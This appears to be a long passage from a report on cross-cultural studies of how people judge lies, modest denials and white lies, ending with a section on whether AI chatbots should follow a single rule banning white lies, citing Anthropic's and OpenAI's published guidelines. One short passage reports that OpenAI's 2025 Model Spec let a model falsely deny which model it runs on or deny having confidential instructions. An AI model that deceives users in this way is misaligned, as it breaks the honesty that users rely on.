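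Erut gives an example from the Shuar and Achuar, two neighbouring peoples of the western Amazon. Suppose a doctor relies on an accurate test and tells a patient that she has less than a year to live, but she is still alive two years later. In a case like this, a large majority of Shuar and Achuar participants said the doctor had lied. None of the 13 other populations had a majority who agreed. Yet Shuar and Achuar participants did not call a broken promise a lie if an unforeseen event had prevented the speaker from keeping it. Erut suggests that they may think some people can know the future and that nobody should assert what they don't know. If so, they could share other people's view of honesty and differ only about what a doctor can know.

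Cantarero and Szarota found in seven countries that people are less willing to call a falsehood a lie when it is kind, but the effect is modest. In their Polish experiment, students rated how far a statement was a lie at an average of 6.00 out of 7 when the speaker was selfish and 5.35 when the speaker was helping someone. In one of Coleman and Kay's stories, a guest praises a dismal party without expecting the hostess to believe it. The praise is not a lie under the traditional definition, but in 7 of Erut's 11 populations only the clearest lie was judged to be more of a lie.

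Erut also asked whether the speaker had done something bad, and these moral judgments varied less across populations than the use of the word "lie" did. In almost every population, the speaker's intent mattered most to these judgments, followed by whether the statement was false, while the speaker's belief made hardly any difference. Researchers can therefore limit the problem by asking how good or bad a statement was without calling it a lie, and asking separately whether it was one.

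### Whether Chinese adults call modest denials lies

Fu and colleagues (2001) found that Chinese adults did not classify denying a good deed as lying. *Older adults are more approving of blunt honesty than younger adults* (O'Connor, Kea and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this, because its participants in Canada, Singapore and China correctly labelled about 95% of statements as truths or lies.

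The 95% figure alone does not show that Chinese participants recognised modesty lies as lies. Each person labelled 12 statements, only two of which were modesty lies. If the Chinese participants had mislabelled nine in ten of their modesty lies, and nobody had made any other mistake, overall accuracy would still have been 95%. The number of people in each analysis is better evidence, because the researchers analysed only correctly labelled statements. The published statistics for modesty lies imply that 400 of the 401 participants were included, so practically every Chinese participant must have called at least one of the two modest denials a lie.

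Several things could explain the conflict:

- **The answers on offer.** The 2022 questionnaire allowed only "truth" or "lie". A participant who thought a modest denial was neither would probably have chosen "lie", because it was plainly untrue. If participants in 2001 had more freedom, some could have declined to call it a lie.
- **The characters.** The earlier stories were about children, while those in 2022 were about adults who had given money or won an award. A child who denies a good deed may seem to be showing good manners, and an adult who does so may seem to be hiding a fact.
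- **A change in the language.** This is less likely, because the older Chinese participants in 2022 were already middle-aged in 2001, and they labelled the denials correctly too.

Other evidence also makes it doubtful that the Chinese word for "lie" generally excludes modest denials. If Mandarin speakers give falsity as much weight as Adha found, they should readily call a false denial a lie. Erut cites a 2013 study by Chen and colleagues in which Chinese participants were more inclined than Americans to call false statements lies, but less inclined to condemn them. The 2001 result probably depended on the stories and the form of the question. Researchers could test this by giving one group of Chinese adults two labels to choose from and another group three.

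### Different uses of the rating scale

Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and others tend to choose high numbers. In this invented example, people in three countries have the same preferences. People in country A use the whole scale. Compared with them, people in country B give ratings half as far from zero, and people in country C rate everything one point higher.

| Statement | A | B | C |
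|---|---|---|---|
| White lie | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Blunt truth | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lie hiding a theft | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Truthful admission of a theft | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Average of the four | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Someone who looked only at lies about theft would conclude that people in B and C are more tolerant than people in A. Centring, which subtracts each person's average from all of their ratings, turns C's ratings into +1, −1, −2 and +2, the same as A's. It doesn't change B's ratings, because their average is already zero. To make B's ratings match as well, the researcher also has to divide each person's centred ratings by their standard deviation.

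These corrections can also remove real differences. If people in C truly approved of everything more, centring would hide it. It is safer to add items unrelated to lying, such as a story about returning a lost wallet, and use those ratings to estimate how each person uses the scale. Researchers can also count how many people rate the lie above the truth. In the example, everyone in all three countries rates the white lie above the blunt truth.

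The Chinese participants in 2022 may have avoided the ends of the scale, which would make them look more lenient towards self-serving lies. But avoiding the ends can't turn a negative rating into a positive one, so it doesn't explain why Chinese adults in 2001 rated modest denials positively. It also can't explain the large age difference in ratings of white lies within China, unless older and younger people used the scale differently.

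O'Connor and colleagues found that students scored higher than older adults on both collectivism and individualism. The students may have held both sets of values more strongly, or they may simply have chosen higher numbers.

### Comparing oneself with one's own society

People rating how much they value harmony usually judge what counts as a lot by comparing themselves with those around them. A Chinese woman who consults her parents less often than her friends do may rate herself low, while a Canadian man who consults his more often than his friends do may rate himself high. She could score no higher than he does even if she consults her parents twice as often.

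*What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine and colleagues, 2002) describes the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves by comparison with others in their own culture. People who knew both cultures well agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary self-ratings did not show this difference. When the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with, the expected differences grew larger. The argument relies partly on the judgment of the people who knew both cultures, who may have been repeating a stereotype.

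The effect could have influenced the 2022 mediation analysis, in which collectivism averaged 4.37 in China, 4.22 in Canada and 4.15 in Singapore on a scale from 1 to 6. If people were comparing themselves with their compatriots, the true gaps may be larger, and collectivism could explain more than the reported 16% of the difference in ratings of white lies. However, the questionnaire asked how often people did things, from never to always, and people are less likely to answer that by comparing themselves with others than if they were asked how collectivist they are.

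People may also rate a lie by comparing it with what others around them usually do. Where everyone praises gifts they dislike, "somewhat bad" may mean worse than the usual lie. Researchers can give everyone the same standard by having them first rate fixed examples, such as a trivial compliment and a serious fraud, and then placing each person's other ratings between those two. For self-descriptions, researchers can ask how many times someone consulted their family last month.

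### Translation and survey language

Translating a questionnaire back into the original language catches obvious errors but not every difference in tone. According to Adha, Mandarin, Hungarian and Russian have expressions for a white lie that contain the word "lie". Indonesian has no specific term, and the closest is *basa-basi*, roughly "small talk". Asking whether *basa-basi* is acceptable would sound much milder than asking whether white lies are.

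A poor translation can also hide how people think. In Erut's study, the version for the Shipibo, an Indigenous group in Peru, was translated from Spanish during the interviews. None of the three elements had a clear effect on the answers, and Erut left the sample out. The Shipibo may well distinguish lies from mistakes as sharply as other groups do.

Even a perfect translation can't separate the effect of country from the effect of language. In the 2022 study, all the Canadians answered in English and online, while all the Chinese participants answered in Mandarin and on paper. Participants in Singapore could choose the language, but people who choose Mandarin may differ in other ways from those who choose English.

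Assigning participants a language at random separates the effect of language from the effect of country. *Does second language decrease cyber deception?* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) randomly assigned Chinese speakers aged about 21 to read stories about online deception in either Chinese or English. Participants rated how likely other people were to tell each lie and how willing they would be to tell it themselves. The researchers also call these ratings "acceptability", but they measure predictions and intentions.

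In the first experiment, with 120 people, language made no reliable difference to ratings of white lies, but participants rated self-serving lies higher in English. The second experiment had another 120 people compare a white lie with the truth in the same situation, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Question | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are others to tell the white lie? | 68.9 | 69.0 |
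| How willing are you to tell the white lie? | 71.3 | 64.3 |
| How willing are you to tell the truth? | 31.5 | 38.4 |

In English, people still preferred the white lie to the truth, but by 26 points rather than 40. Their willingness to tell a white lie dropped by about 7% of the scale's length. In the 2022 study, China scored higher than Canada and Singapore, also by about 7% of that study's scale, so language could matter as much as country, though the two studies asked different questions.

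Some of the "white lies" in Zhang and Wang's experiments were not told to spare anyone's feelings. In one, an employee protects a co-worker by telling the boss that he doesn't know who made a mistake. The results for self-serving lies were also inconsistent. Answering in English raised the ratings in the first experiment but lowered people's own willingness to tell such lies in the third. And answering in a second language differs from answering in a first, so the experiments can't show how Mandarin compares with English for native speakers of each.

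The experiments are relevant to the 2019 video study, in which Chinese students in Canada judged clips in English. If English made the students less willing to tell white lies, that could help explain why they did not show the preference for them the researchers had expected.

### Whether the questions work the same way

Measurement invariance means that people with the same attitude give the same answers whichever country they live in, apart from random error. Researchers usually test it with a model in which each answer depends on the attitude they want to measure:

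$$\text{answer} = \text{starting point} + \text{weight} \times \text{attitude} + \text{error}$$

To compare how attitudes to lying relate to something else, such as age, across countries, researchers need people's general attitude to affect their rating of a particular story equally strongly in each country. To compare national averages, they also need people whose general attitude is neutral to rate that story equally favourably in each country.

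Suppose that people in two countries are equally tolerant of white lies and rate three of them, about a gift, a haircut and a host's cooking. In one country guests always praise the food, so people there rate the lie about the cooking 1.5 points higher. This custom alone makes the countries' average ratings differ by 0.5 points, slightly more than the actual gap between China and the other two countries in 2022.

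To check for this, researchers fit the model twice, once with the same weights and starting points in every country and once allowing them to differ. If the first version fits clearly worse, they look for the story responsible and either drop it or let its weight and starting point differ between countries.

Few cross-cultural studies of lying seem to test whether their measures work the same way in each country, and many could not. O'Connor and colleagues used two stories for each kind of lie, too few for a proper test, and Erut used a single question for each judgment. The 30-item questionnaire on collectivism and individualism was long enough to test. O'Connor and colleagues report its reliability, but even when a scale is reliable in every country, people with the same views may score higher in one country than in another.

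### Stories, samples and approved answers

When a study uses only two stories for each type of lie, one story can produce the whole result. Older adults in 2022 appeared more lenient than students towards self-serving lies, but only because they were more lenient about hiding an affair. The two age groups did not differ reliably about hiding a theft, so a study with only that story would have found no age difference, while one with only the affair story would have found a larger one. Researchers who want to generalise to white lies need to treat their stories, like their participants, as a sample, and check whether the result survives when they leave out each story in turn.

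Stories written in one culture can also leave out situations that matter in another. *Culture and Moral Evaluations of Lies and Truths*, a study of children that included a group in Iran, added stories about *taarof*, a form of politeness that many Iranians use every day, to the usual ones about politeness, modesty and wrongdoing. Ideally, people in every country studied would supply some of the stories, and everyone would rate all of them.

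A country's results also depend on who is surveyed. Students and older adults in Canada and China disagreed about white lies, so a study of only one group would misrepresent the country. The 2022 study included both groups, but nobody in their thirties, forties or fifties. To estimate a national average, researchers would have to recruit people of every age and weight their answers to match the population.

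Participants may also give the answer they think others will approve of, and what others approve of could be modesty in one country and honesty in another. Researchers can check for this by comparing what people say about themselves with what they say about others. Zhang and Wang's participants did not seem embarrassed about white lies, since those who answered in Chinese rated their own willingness to tell them at 71 and the likelihood that others would at 69. A comparison of several countries would need the same check in each.

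### Rating a lie alone or against the truth

A lie can look better or worse when people also see the alternative. The forced choice that Ma and colleagues used can also hide differences that appear in separate ratings. Suppose people in one country rate a modest lie +1 and the matching truth +1.5, and people in another rate them −1 and −0.5. The first group approves of the lie and the second disapproves, but both groups pick the truth-teller in a forced choice.

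Everyone in the 2022 study rated both statements, but researchers could limit their analysis to each person's first rating, made before seeing the alternative. By the second story, participants would expect an alternative, so only the first story can test how they rate a statement without comparing it to another.

### A better study

A study that dealt with most of these problems would have the following features:

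1. Several hundred adults of all ages in each of at least six countries, including more than one individualist and more than one collectivist country. About 350 people per country would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap half the size of the one between China and the other two countries in 2022.
2. At least eight stories for each kind of lie, with some written in every country, so that researchers can test for invariance and check that no single story produces the result.
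3. Separate questions about whether the statement is a lie, how good or bad it is, and whether the participant would say it, with "neither" as a possible answer to the first.
4. Ratings of both the lie and the truth, with some participants seeing only one, and a few unrelated stories to measure how people use the scale.
5. The same online or paper format everywhere, and random assignment of language in bilingual places such as Singapore.

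## Whether people differ in values or in the situations they picture

The woman who quietly paid a neighbour's hospital bill told the neighbour's son that she hadn't. If a reader in one country approves of her answer and a reader in another disapproves, they may weigh honesty and modesty differently, or they may picture different situations. Readers aren't told whether the son will believe her, whether his family would find the debt hard to bear, or whether he would hear "yes" as a request for gratitude. They fill these gaps from experience, so two people with the same values could reach opposite verdicts.

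Telling the readers more about the son should bring their judgments closer together if they only pictured different scenes, but it may not if they differ in values.

### Different meanings of the same act

According to *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (Ragsdale, 2003), the psychologist Karl Duncker raised the general question in 1939. Duncker accepted that societies have judged lending at interest very differently but doubted that they were judging the same practice. In biblical times people mostly borrowed because they were in need, so a lender who charged interest profited from their hardship. Under capitalism borrowers often invest the money, and the lender takes a share of the profit. Someone who objects to exploiting need could condemn the first loan and accept the second. Duncker called such features an act's "situational meaning" and proposed that people who give an act the same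 meaning will value it the same way.

Solomon Asch developed the idea in 1952, arguing that ethical relativism depends on the claim that people can judge the same situation in opposite ways. Different ratings of "denying a good deed" don't establish this, because the phrase may cover different situations. The woman's "no" may be a polite formula in one country and mislead the son in another.

No evidence could count against Duncker's argument if every difference in judgment were taken as a sign that people understood the act differently. Researchers therefore have to find out what an act means to people without inferring it from how they judge the act. In 1985 Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had just ranked in a questionnaire, and those who ranked equality high tended to mean something different by it from those who ranked it low. But people who dislike a value may describe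 it unflatteringly, so their rankings may have shaped their explanations.

### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt agreed that a real conflict of values requires both sides to be judging the same thing, and he looked for such a case while living as an observer among the Hopi, a Native American people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experimental Moral Philosophy*). In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he concluded that some basic moral attitudes of the Hopi and of white Americans differed in ways that factual beliefs could not explain. In his best-known example, Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that most soon died, and adults did not object. Brandt found no sign that the Hopi believed birds were unable to feel pain.

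The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later criticised the study. Evidence of this kind is hard to complete because an observer can rule out only the beliefs he thinks to ask about.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) made a similar case using research in the United States by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, describes one of the experiments. Employers around the country received a letter from a supposed job applicant with one conviction. In some letters he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

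Every employer who received the letter about the killing read the same account. Doris and his co-authors find it hard to imagine a further fact that would make northerners and southerners agree, and conclude that the two groups have different attitudes to insults. A follower of Duncker could reply that the employers pictured different consequences. A southerner may assume that a man who walks away from such a challenge will lose the respect of everyone he knows, while a northerner may assume that people will forget about it in a week.

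Fraser and Hauser (2010) objected that the two regions differed only in how strongly they disapproved, and that this is not a real moral disagreement. The same objection applies to much of the research on lying. For example, Canadian and Chinese professionals both leaned against false promises in business, but the Chinese professionals did so less strongly. Fraser and Hauser preferred an example from Mexico, where rural Mayan people did not judge a harmful action worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users did judge the action worse.

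Doris and Plakias presented their conclusion as tentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that disagreements might also disappear if people reflected more carefully on their views, and that philosophers don't agree on what careful reflection involves.

### Modesty as a safe default

The best experimental support for the situational reading comes from the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues. They started from a 1999 study in which Kim and Markus offered airport travellers a choice of five pens in two colours. East Asians chose the more common colour more often than Westerners did, which Kim and Markus took to show that East Asians prefer to conform. Yamagishi's team suspected that East Asians liked the unusual pen just as much as Westerners did but left it for others out of *enryo*, Japanese restraint meant to avoid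 giving offence.

In 2008 they asked Americans and Japanese to imagine choosing one of five pens, of which only one had the unusual colour. Some participants learned that they would choose first in a group of five, some that they would choose last, and some learned nothing about the order. Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi (2011), in *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players*, report these shares choosing the unusual pen:

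| What participants knew | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the order | 70% | 53% |
| They would choose first | 47% | 45% |
| They would choose last | 72% | 71% |

The groups differed only when the situation was unclear. In that case, the Japanese chose much as they did when choosing first, and the Americans much as they did when choosing last. Yamagishi's team called each response a default strategy, a rule people follow until they see a sign that it doesn't apply. The Japanese default is to assume that one's choice might offend somebody, which makes sense where people who fall out with their group have trouble finding another.

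Hashimoto and colleagues then ran the comparison between choosing first and choosing last with real pens and 61 Japanese students. Only 2 of the 30 who chose first took the unusual colour, compared with 15 of the 31 who chose last. In a second study, of 106 Sapporo residents, those who took the more common colour worried more about how others saw them.

The team applied the same idea to modesty by giving Japanese participants a 20-question test of cognitive ability and asking whether they had scored above or below their school's average (Suzuki and Yamagishi, 2004). More than two-thirds answered "below" when they had no reason to be accurate, but more than two-thirds answered "above" when a correct answer earned a bonus. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a third of those not offered the bonus would have answered differently if offered it. That comes close to telling the experimenter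 a modesty lie, although some may have answered out of habit without considering what they believed.

Yamagishi and colleagues later compared Japanese and American participants in *Modesty in self-presentation* (2012). Without a bonus, the Americans, especially the men, rated themselves highly and the Japanese rated themselves low, but this difference disappeared when participants were offered a bonus.

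### Doubts about the paid experiments

Other researchers have found weaker effects. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, point out that in one of the 2012 studies the paid ratings came eight months after the unpaid ones, so something else may have changed in between. They instead randomly assigned 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada to paid or unpaid conditions. Students spread ten coins or tokens over ten bands to show where they thought they ranked on tests of maths and empathy, and paid students kept any coins in the correct band.

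Payment had no clear effect on the rank the Japanese students claimed. Paid students placed themselves only about 4 percentile points higher than unpaid students did, a difference that could be chance. Their overestimate of their own rank was 11 points larger, which brought it to about the level of the other groups, but the remaining 7 or 8 points arose because they did worse on the tests. The larger overestimate is therefore weaker support for Yamagishi than it looks.

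Duttle and Shichijo (2015), in *Default or Reactance?*, paid German and Japanese students for correctly estimating their rank on a puzzle test. They first reminded about half the students of their nationality. Among the 52 Germans and 26 Japanese who did not get this reminder, 48% of the Germans and 38% of the Japanese ranked themselves too high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After controls for sex, the Japanese ranked themselves about 0.6 of a quintile lower than the Germans (p = 0.08). The same students' unpaid ratings of their maths skills and fitness did not differ reliably by country either, so there may have been little difference for payment to remove.

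Findings from indirect measures of self-regard also conflict. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite studies in which East Asians were less self-flattering than Westerners even on indirect measures. Live Science's *Self-Esteem Myth Busted* describes research in which Japanese students linked words about themselves with pleasant words more readily than Chinese or American students did. But a person can feel warmly about herself and still believe she did badly on a test.

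### Describing oneself and judging someone else

A default strategy explains what people say about themselves, but vignette participants judge somebody else and lose nothing by approving of a character who takes credit for a gift. If Chinese adults rated truthful admissions negatively in 2001, fear of seeming boastful themselves does not obviously explain those ratings.

The default could still affect their ratings. Readers may excuse the woman's denial because they imagine her facing the risk they would face in her place. They may also give the experimenter whatever answer seems safest, in which case the rating would not be a moral judgment.

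Admitting a good deed is risky only if other people think less of those who admit one, or if people believe that others do. If others do disapprove, there is still a difference in values under the situational reading, but it lies in the people the reader imagines rather than in the reader. If everyone merely expects disapproval, a custom of modesty could survive even though few people privately support it.

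Duttle and Shichijo's survey of 114 Japanese students hints that people may differ in the situations they picture. Participants rated themselves slightly below average in physical fitness and slightly above average on an intelligence test, where accurate estimates earned a bonus. They expected a typical Japanese student to claim to be about average in both cases. They may therefore have underestimated how much money would change other people's answers, though the students' self-ratings could also have differed because one question was about fitness and the other about intelligence.

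### Evidence for a difference in values

The reasons people give can help show whether they differ in values or in the situations they picture. A reader who says "his family would feel they had to repay her" is describing a consequence and might change her mind if the son were rich, while one who says "nobody should take credit for kindness" is stating a principle. However, the cross-cultural studies of adults rely mostly on ratings and provide little evidence about reasons.

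The most suggestive reasons people gave come from Trompenaars's workshops on the road accident, where a British and a French participant drew opposite conclusions from a serious injury. Picturing the accident differently probably doesn't explain their disagreement, but the story is only an anecdote.

Some differences also remain when researchers specify the listener and the stakes. In the excavator experiment, which specified both, Chinese participants were still more willing than Americans to use questionable tactics on a compatriot. In the 2002 study by Seiter and colleagues, Chinese participants were more accepting than Americans of malicious lies to a spouse, which are harder to interpret charitably than polite lies.

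These results only moderately favour a difference in values, because readers given a label such as "buyer" or "spouse" still have to imagine what that person expects to hear. Readers can also disagree about events that the story describes. In *Cultural Psychological Processes Underlying Workplace Remuneration in Japanese and European American Contexts*, Japanese and European American participants read the same accounts of a success at work and credited different people and factors. Someone who thinks the team earned the success will regard "I didn't do much" as nearly true.

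Zhang and Wang's language experiment favours the situational reading, because the Chinese speakers who answered in English were less willing to tell white lies but presumably had the same values as the others. English may have made them imagine a conversation with different manners, or they may have reacted less strongly to stories in a second language.

### One vignette under three explanations

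A simple model shows what each reading predicts about the woman who paid the hospital bill. Let *M* be the credit a reader gives her for modesty, in points on the scale from −3 to +3. Let *p* be the chance, in the reader's mind, that her denial will mislead the son, and *H* the number of points the reader takes off if it certainly will. Then:

$$\text{rating} = M - H \times p$$

Suppose readers in country A rate the denial +0.5 on average and readers in country B rate it −0.5. At least three explanations fit:

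- **They picture different sons.** All readers have *M* = 1.5 and *H* = 3, but those in A think there is a one in three chance of misleading him and those in B think it is two in three.
- **They weigh honesty differently.** All readers have *M* = 1.5 and think the chance is one in two, but *H* is 2 in A and 4 in B.
- **They weigh modesty differently.** All readers have *H* = 3 and think the chance is one in two, but *M* is 2 in A and 1 in B.

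The table gives the ratings in A and B that each explanation predicts if the story adds what the son knows.

| Explanation | Nothing stated | Son already knows she paid | Son has no idea and will believe her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pictures | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| Different weight on honesty | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1.5 / +1.5 | −0.5 / −2.5 |
| Different weight on modesty | +0.5 / −0.5 | +2 / +1 | −1 / −2 |

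If the son already knows, the denial deceives no one, so it doesn't matter how much weight readers give to honesty. The two countries then agree under both of the first two explanations, and a researcher who tested only this version might wrongly conclude that they had the same values. Any gap that remains is evidence that the countries value modesty differently.

The version in which the son will believe her distinguishes between the other two explanations. The gap between readers' judgments disappears in this version if they had only imagined the son differently, and doubles if they weigh honesty differently.

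It also matters whether the woman knows that the son knows. If both know, her denial is a formality like the servant's "not at home", and under the traditional definition it isn't a lie. If the son has seen the receipt without her knowing, she still means to deceive him, so she is lying, though the lie fails. Readers could also disagree about that case because they give intentions different weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barrett and colleagues (2016) found that intentions had a major effect on moral judgments in some of the ten societies they studied, including both Western ones, and little or no effect in others.

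### An experiment to separate them

To test these predictions, researchers could randomly assign adults in at least two countries to one of three versions of the story:

1. The story doesn't mention what the son knows.
2. The son saw the receipt, and the woman knows that he did.
3. The son has no idea who paid and will believe whatever she tells him.

Each participant would rate both "No, it wasn't me" and "Yes, it was". Afterwards they would estimate how likely the son was to believe the denial, describe what he would think of her if she said yes, and explain their ratings. The estimate measures *p* directly and shows whether participants accepted what they read in the third version, since some may assume that nobody would believe such a denial.

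Researchers also need to test judgments of the truthful answer this way. Half the participants could read that the son only wants to know whom to thank and will think no less of her for telling him. This sentence should reduce Chinese readers' disapproval of "yes" if they disapproved because it might sound like a request for praise, but it should change little if they think people should keep their good deeds to themselves whatever others think.

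With two countries and three versions, a study would need about 750 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation in the gap between the countries from one version to another. Detecting a change half that size would take about 3,000 people. The study would need fewer people if each participant rated all three versions, but participants would soon guess what the researchers were testing.

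Even a clear result would not fully settle Duncker's general question. If the gap survived every version, a defender of the situational reading could still suggest another unstated fact to explain it, such as how close neighbours usually are. But the experiment can test particular assumptions about what readers picture, and each one that fails to explain the gap makes the situational reading less plausible.

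Existing data don't show which explanation of adults' judgments of lies is right. The pen experiment is strong evidence that people with similar preferences can act differently because they interpret an unclear situation differently, but nobody in it lied or judged a lie. Japanese children judged admitting a good deed more harshly when it was done in public, which suggests that the audience affects moral ratings too. The weaker modesty effect among Chinese children raised in Canada fits every explanation, since growing up there could change both their values and what they expect listeners to believe. Different meanings of the word "lie" could also add to the gap.

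### Shared values, ranked differently

Readers who weigh honesty or modesty differently may still hold both values. In the model, everyone in both countries judges the woman more favorably for her modesty and less favorably for deceiving the son, and people differ only in how much.

Studies in 21 countries, summarised in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research projects, suggest that people value modesty across cultures. People used it to manage how others saw them rather than to put themselves down, although its extent and style varied. People within a country may also rank modesty and truthfulness differently. Chinese students in the experiments by Ma and colleagues were divided over whether a modest liar or a truth-teller deserved more praise, even though they had read the same story and presumably knew similar classrooms.

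C. D. Meyers argued in 2013 that people on opposite sides of many moral disputes share the same values, which would make the disputes less of a threat to the idea of objective moral truth. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, argues that this explanation fails. In the cases of the woman and the son, agreeing that honesty and modesty are both good doesn't settle which should take priority.

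People may also differ both in how they rank values and in the situation they picture, and the proposed experiment could estimate how much each difference contributes. Suppose readers in A and B both rate the denial +1.5 if the son knows the truth, but readers in A rate it −0.5 and readers in B rate it −1 if he will believe her. Under the model, *H* is then 2 in A and 2.5 in B. To give the original ratings of +0.5 and −0.5, readers must have put the chance of misleading him at 50% in A and 80% in B. If readers in B had also pictured a 50% chance, they would have rated the denial +0.25, and the original gap would have shrunk by three-quarters. If readers in A had instead pictured an 80% chance, the gap would have shrunk by 60%. With these invented numbers, most of the disagreement would be about whether the son would be misled, and a smaller part about how much honesty matters.

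## What the variation means for a single AI rule on white lies

A person can decide whether to praise a friend's cooking one dinner at a time, but a company that runs an AI chatbot has to decide in advance how the chatbot will answer everyone who asks about their cooking, wherever they live. The company has to decide both whether to use one rule for all countries and whether to forbid white lies. These are separate questions because a single rule could allow white lies everywhere.

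### What developers' rules say

Anthropic forbids its AI system, Claude, from telling white lies. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Its example of a white lie, telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, is almost the same as Lin's sweater. Many people think this is fine, but Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind". Honesty is not one of the document's absolute limits, though Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

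Anthropic gives several reasons, and two apply directly to white lies. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them. And because Claude talks with so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

The rule covers more than outright lies. Claude is not supposed to create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true remarks, or to placate people with deliberately vague answers. But it may keep an opinion to itself, and it may choose compassionately among true things to say. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done.

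OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the *Model Spec*. The edition of 27 October 2025 states that white lies told to make someone feel better "are not allowed". In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may not say it is sure she will, but it may sympathise, admit that it can't predict her answer, and offer advice on rebuilding trust.

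OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new structure based on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one value is honesty and transparency, and another, care, includes following relevant social norms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The ban on white lies has therefore probably survived, but someone who wants the rule to vary could appeal to the new guidance on social norms.

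Both companies let users ask the system to say false things. Under the 2025 Spec, an explicit instruction from a user or a developer could override the ban on lying, but an implicit one could not. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't being dishonest when it plays a role or lies to a user at that user's request.

The companies differ more on commercial secrets. OpenAI allowed a developer to have its chatbot claim not to know which model it runs on. It also let a model falsely answer "no" if that was the only way to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential. Anthropic lets a business keep the underlying model private, but Claude may not deny being Claude. Both companies depart from ordinary opinion, since people tend to be most lenient about lies that help someone else, including the white lies that both companies ruled out.

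These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new Spec, quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about its models.

### The argument for one rule

The argument for banning white lies everywhere has four premises:

1. People in different countries rank lies by motive in much the same way.
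2. The remaining differences between countries are modest, and researchers can't explain them well.
3. The same system serves users everywhere.
4. Users have to be able to trust its answers.

The first premise is well supported, at least for students in Europe and Mexico, but it supports only part of the conclusion. If people everywhere think kind lies are more acceptable than selfish ones, that is a reason to use the same rule in every country. However, a single rule that allowed white lies would fit the finding at least as well as a ban.

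The second premise is mostly right about the size of the variation. By a rough calculation from the 2022 study, a random Chinese participant would rate a white lie higher than a random Canadian or Singaporean of the same age group a little over 60% of the time. A developer who used nationality to guess which of two users was more tolerant would be right only slightly more often than by chance. The Germans in the 2019 video study differed a lot from the other two groups, but there were only 20 of them.

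The lack of a good explanation for these differences gives less support to the argument for a single rule. If researchers don't know why people in Canada and China differ, they can't predict how people will feel about white lies in countries that nobody has studied. That makes it hard to design a rule that varies by country, but also hard to be confident that one rule will suit everyone.

The third premise is true, but the same system can behave differently with different users. KIberblick reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style depends more on users' preferences, and has added guidance on using memories and earlier conversations. It is harder to work out which norms a user lives by. A Chinese student in Berlin who writes in English gives conflicting clues, and Zhang and Wang's experiment suggests that language alone may matter about as much as country.

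The fourth premise carries most of the weight, and it explains why the single rule should be a ban. Suppose that a share *g* of the poems users submit are good. The system praises all of these, and it also praises a share *w* of the poor ones to be kind. The chance that a poem the system has praised really is good is:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{g}{g + (1 - g) \times w}$$

If 30% of the poems are good, the results are:

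| Share of poor poems the system praises | Chance that a praised poem is good |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A quarter | 63% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 30% |

In the last row, praise carries no information, because a praised poem has the same 30% chance of being good as a poem picked at random. If a developer allowed white lies only in China, praise would be less informative for Chinese users, including those who write well and would like to know it. Some evidence suggests that people in China care about this. Ma and colleagues found that Chinese participants were more willing to trust a truth-teller than a liar as a source of information, even when the lie was only a modest one.

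The calculation assumes that users want an assessment. Some may only want to share a poem, as they would with a friend, and might still enjoy praise that carries no information.

### The argument for a rule that varies

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Norms about white lies differ between countries.
2. A single rule may impose one culture's standard on everyone else.
3. A blunt truth can itself breach a norm.

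Judgments of white lies differ between countries, but the evidence supports a rule that varies from person to person more than one that varies by country. Judgments differed more between age groups in China than between the three countries. If a developer relaxed the rule for everyone in China, the AI would flatter many older people who would prefer frankness.

The second premise is most convincing as a point about power. A few companies choose how their AI systems speak to people in countries that had no say in the choice, and the systems may influence what those people expect of one another. Someone who gets used to frank comments from a chatbot might start to find a friend's polite praise insincere. Anthropic itself worries that an AI system talking with so many people could make their views more alike.

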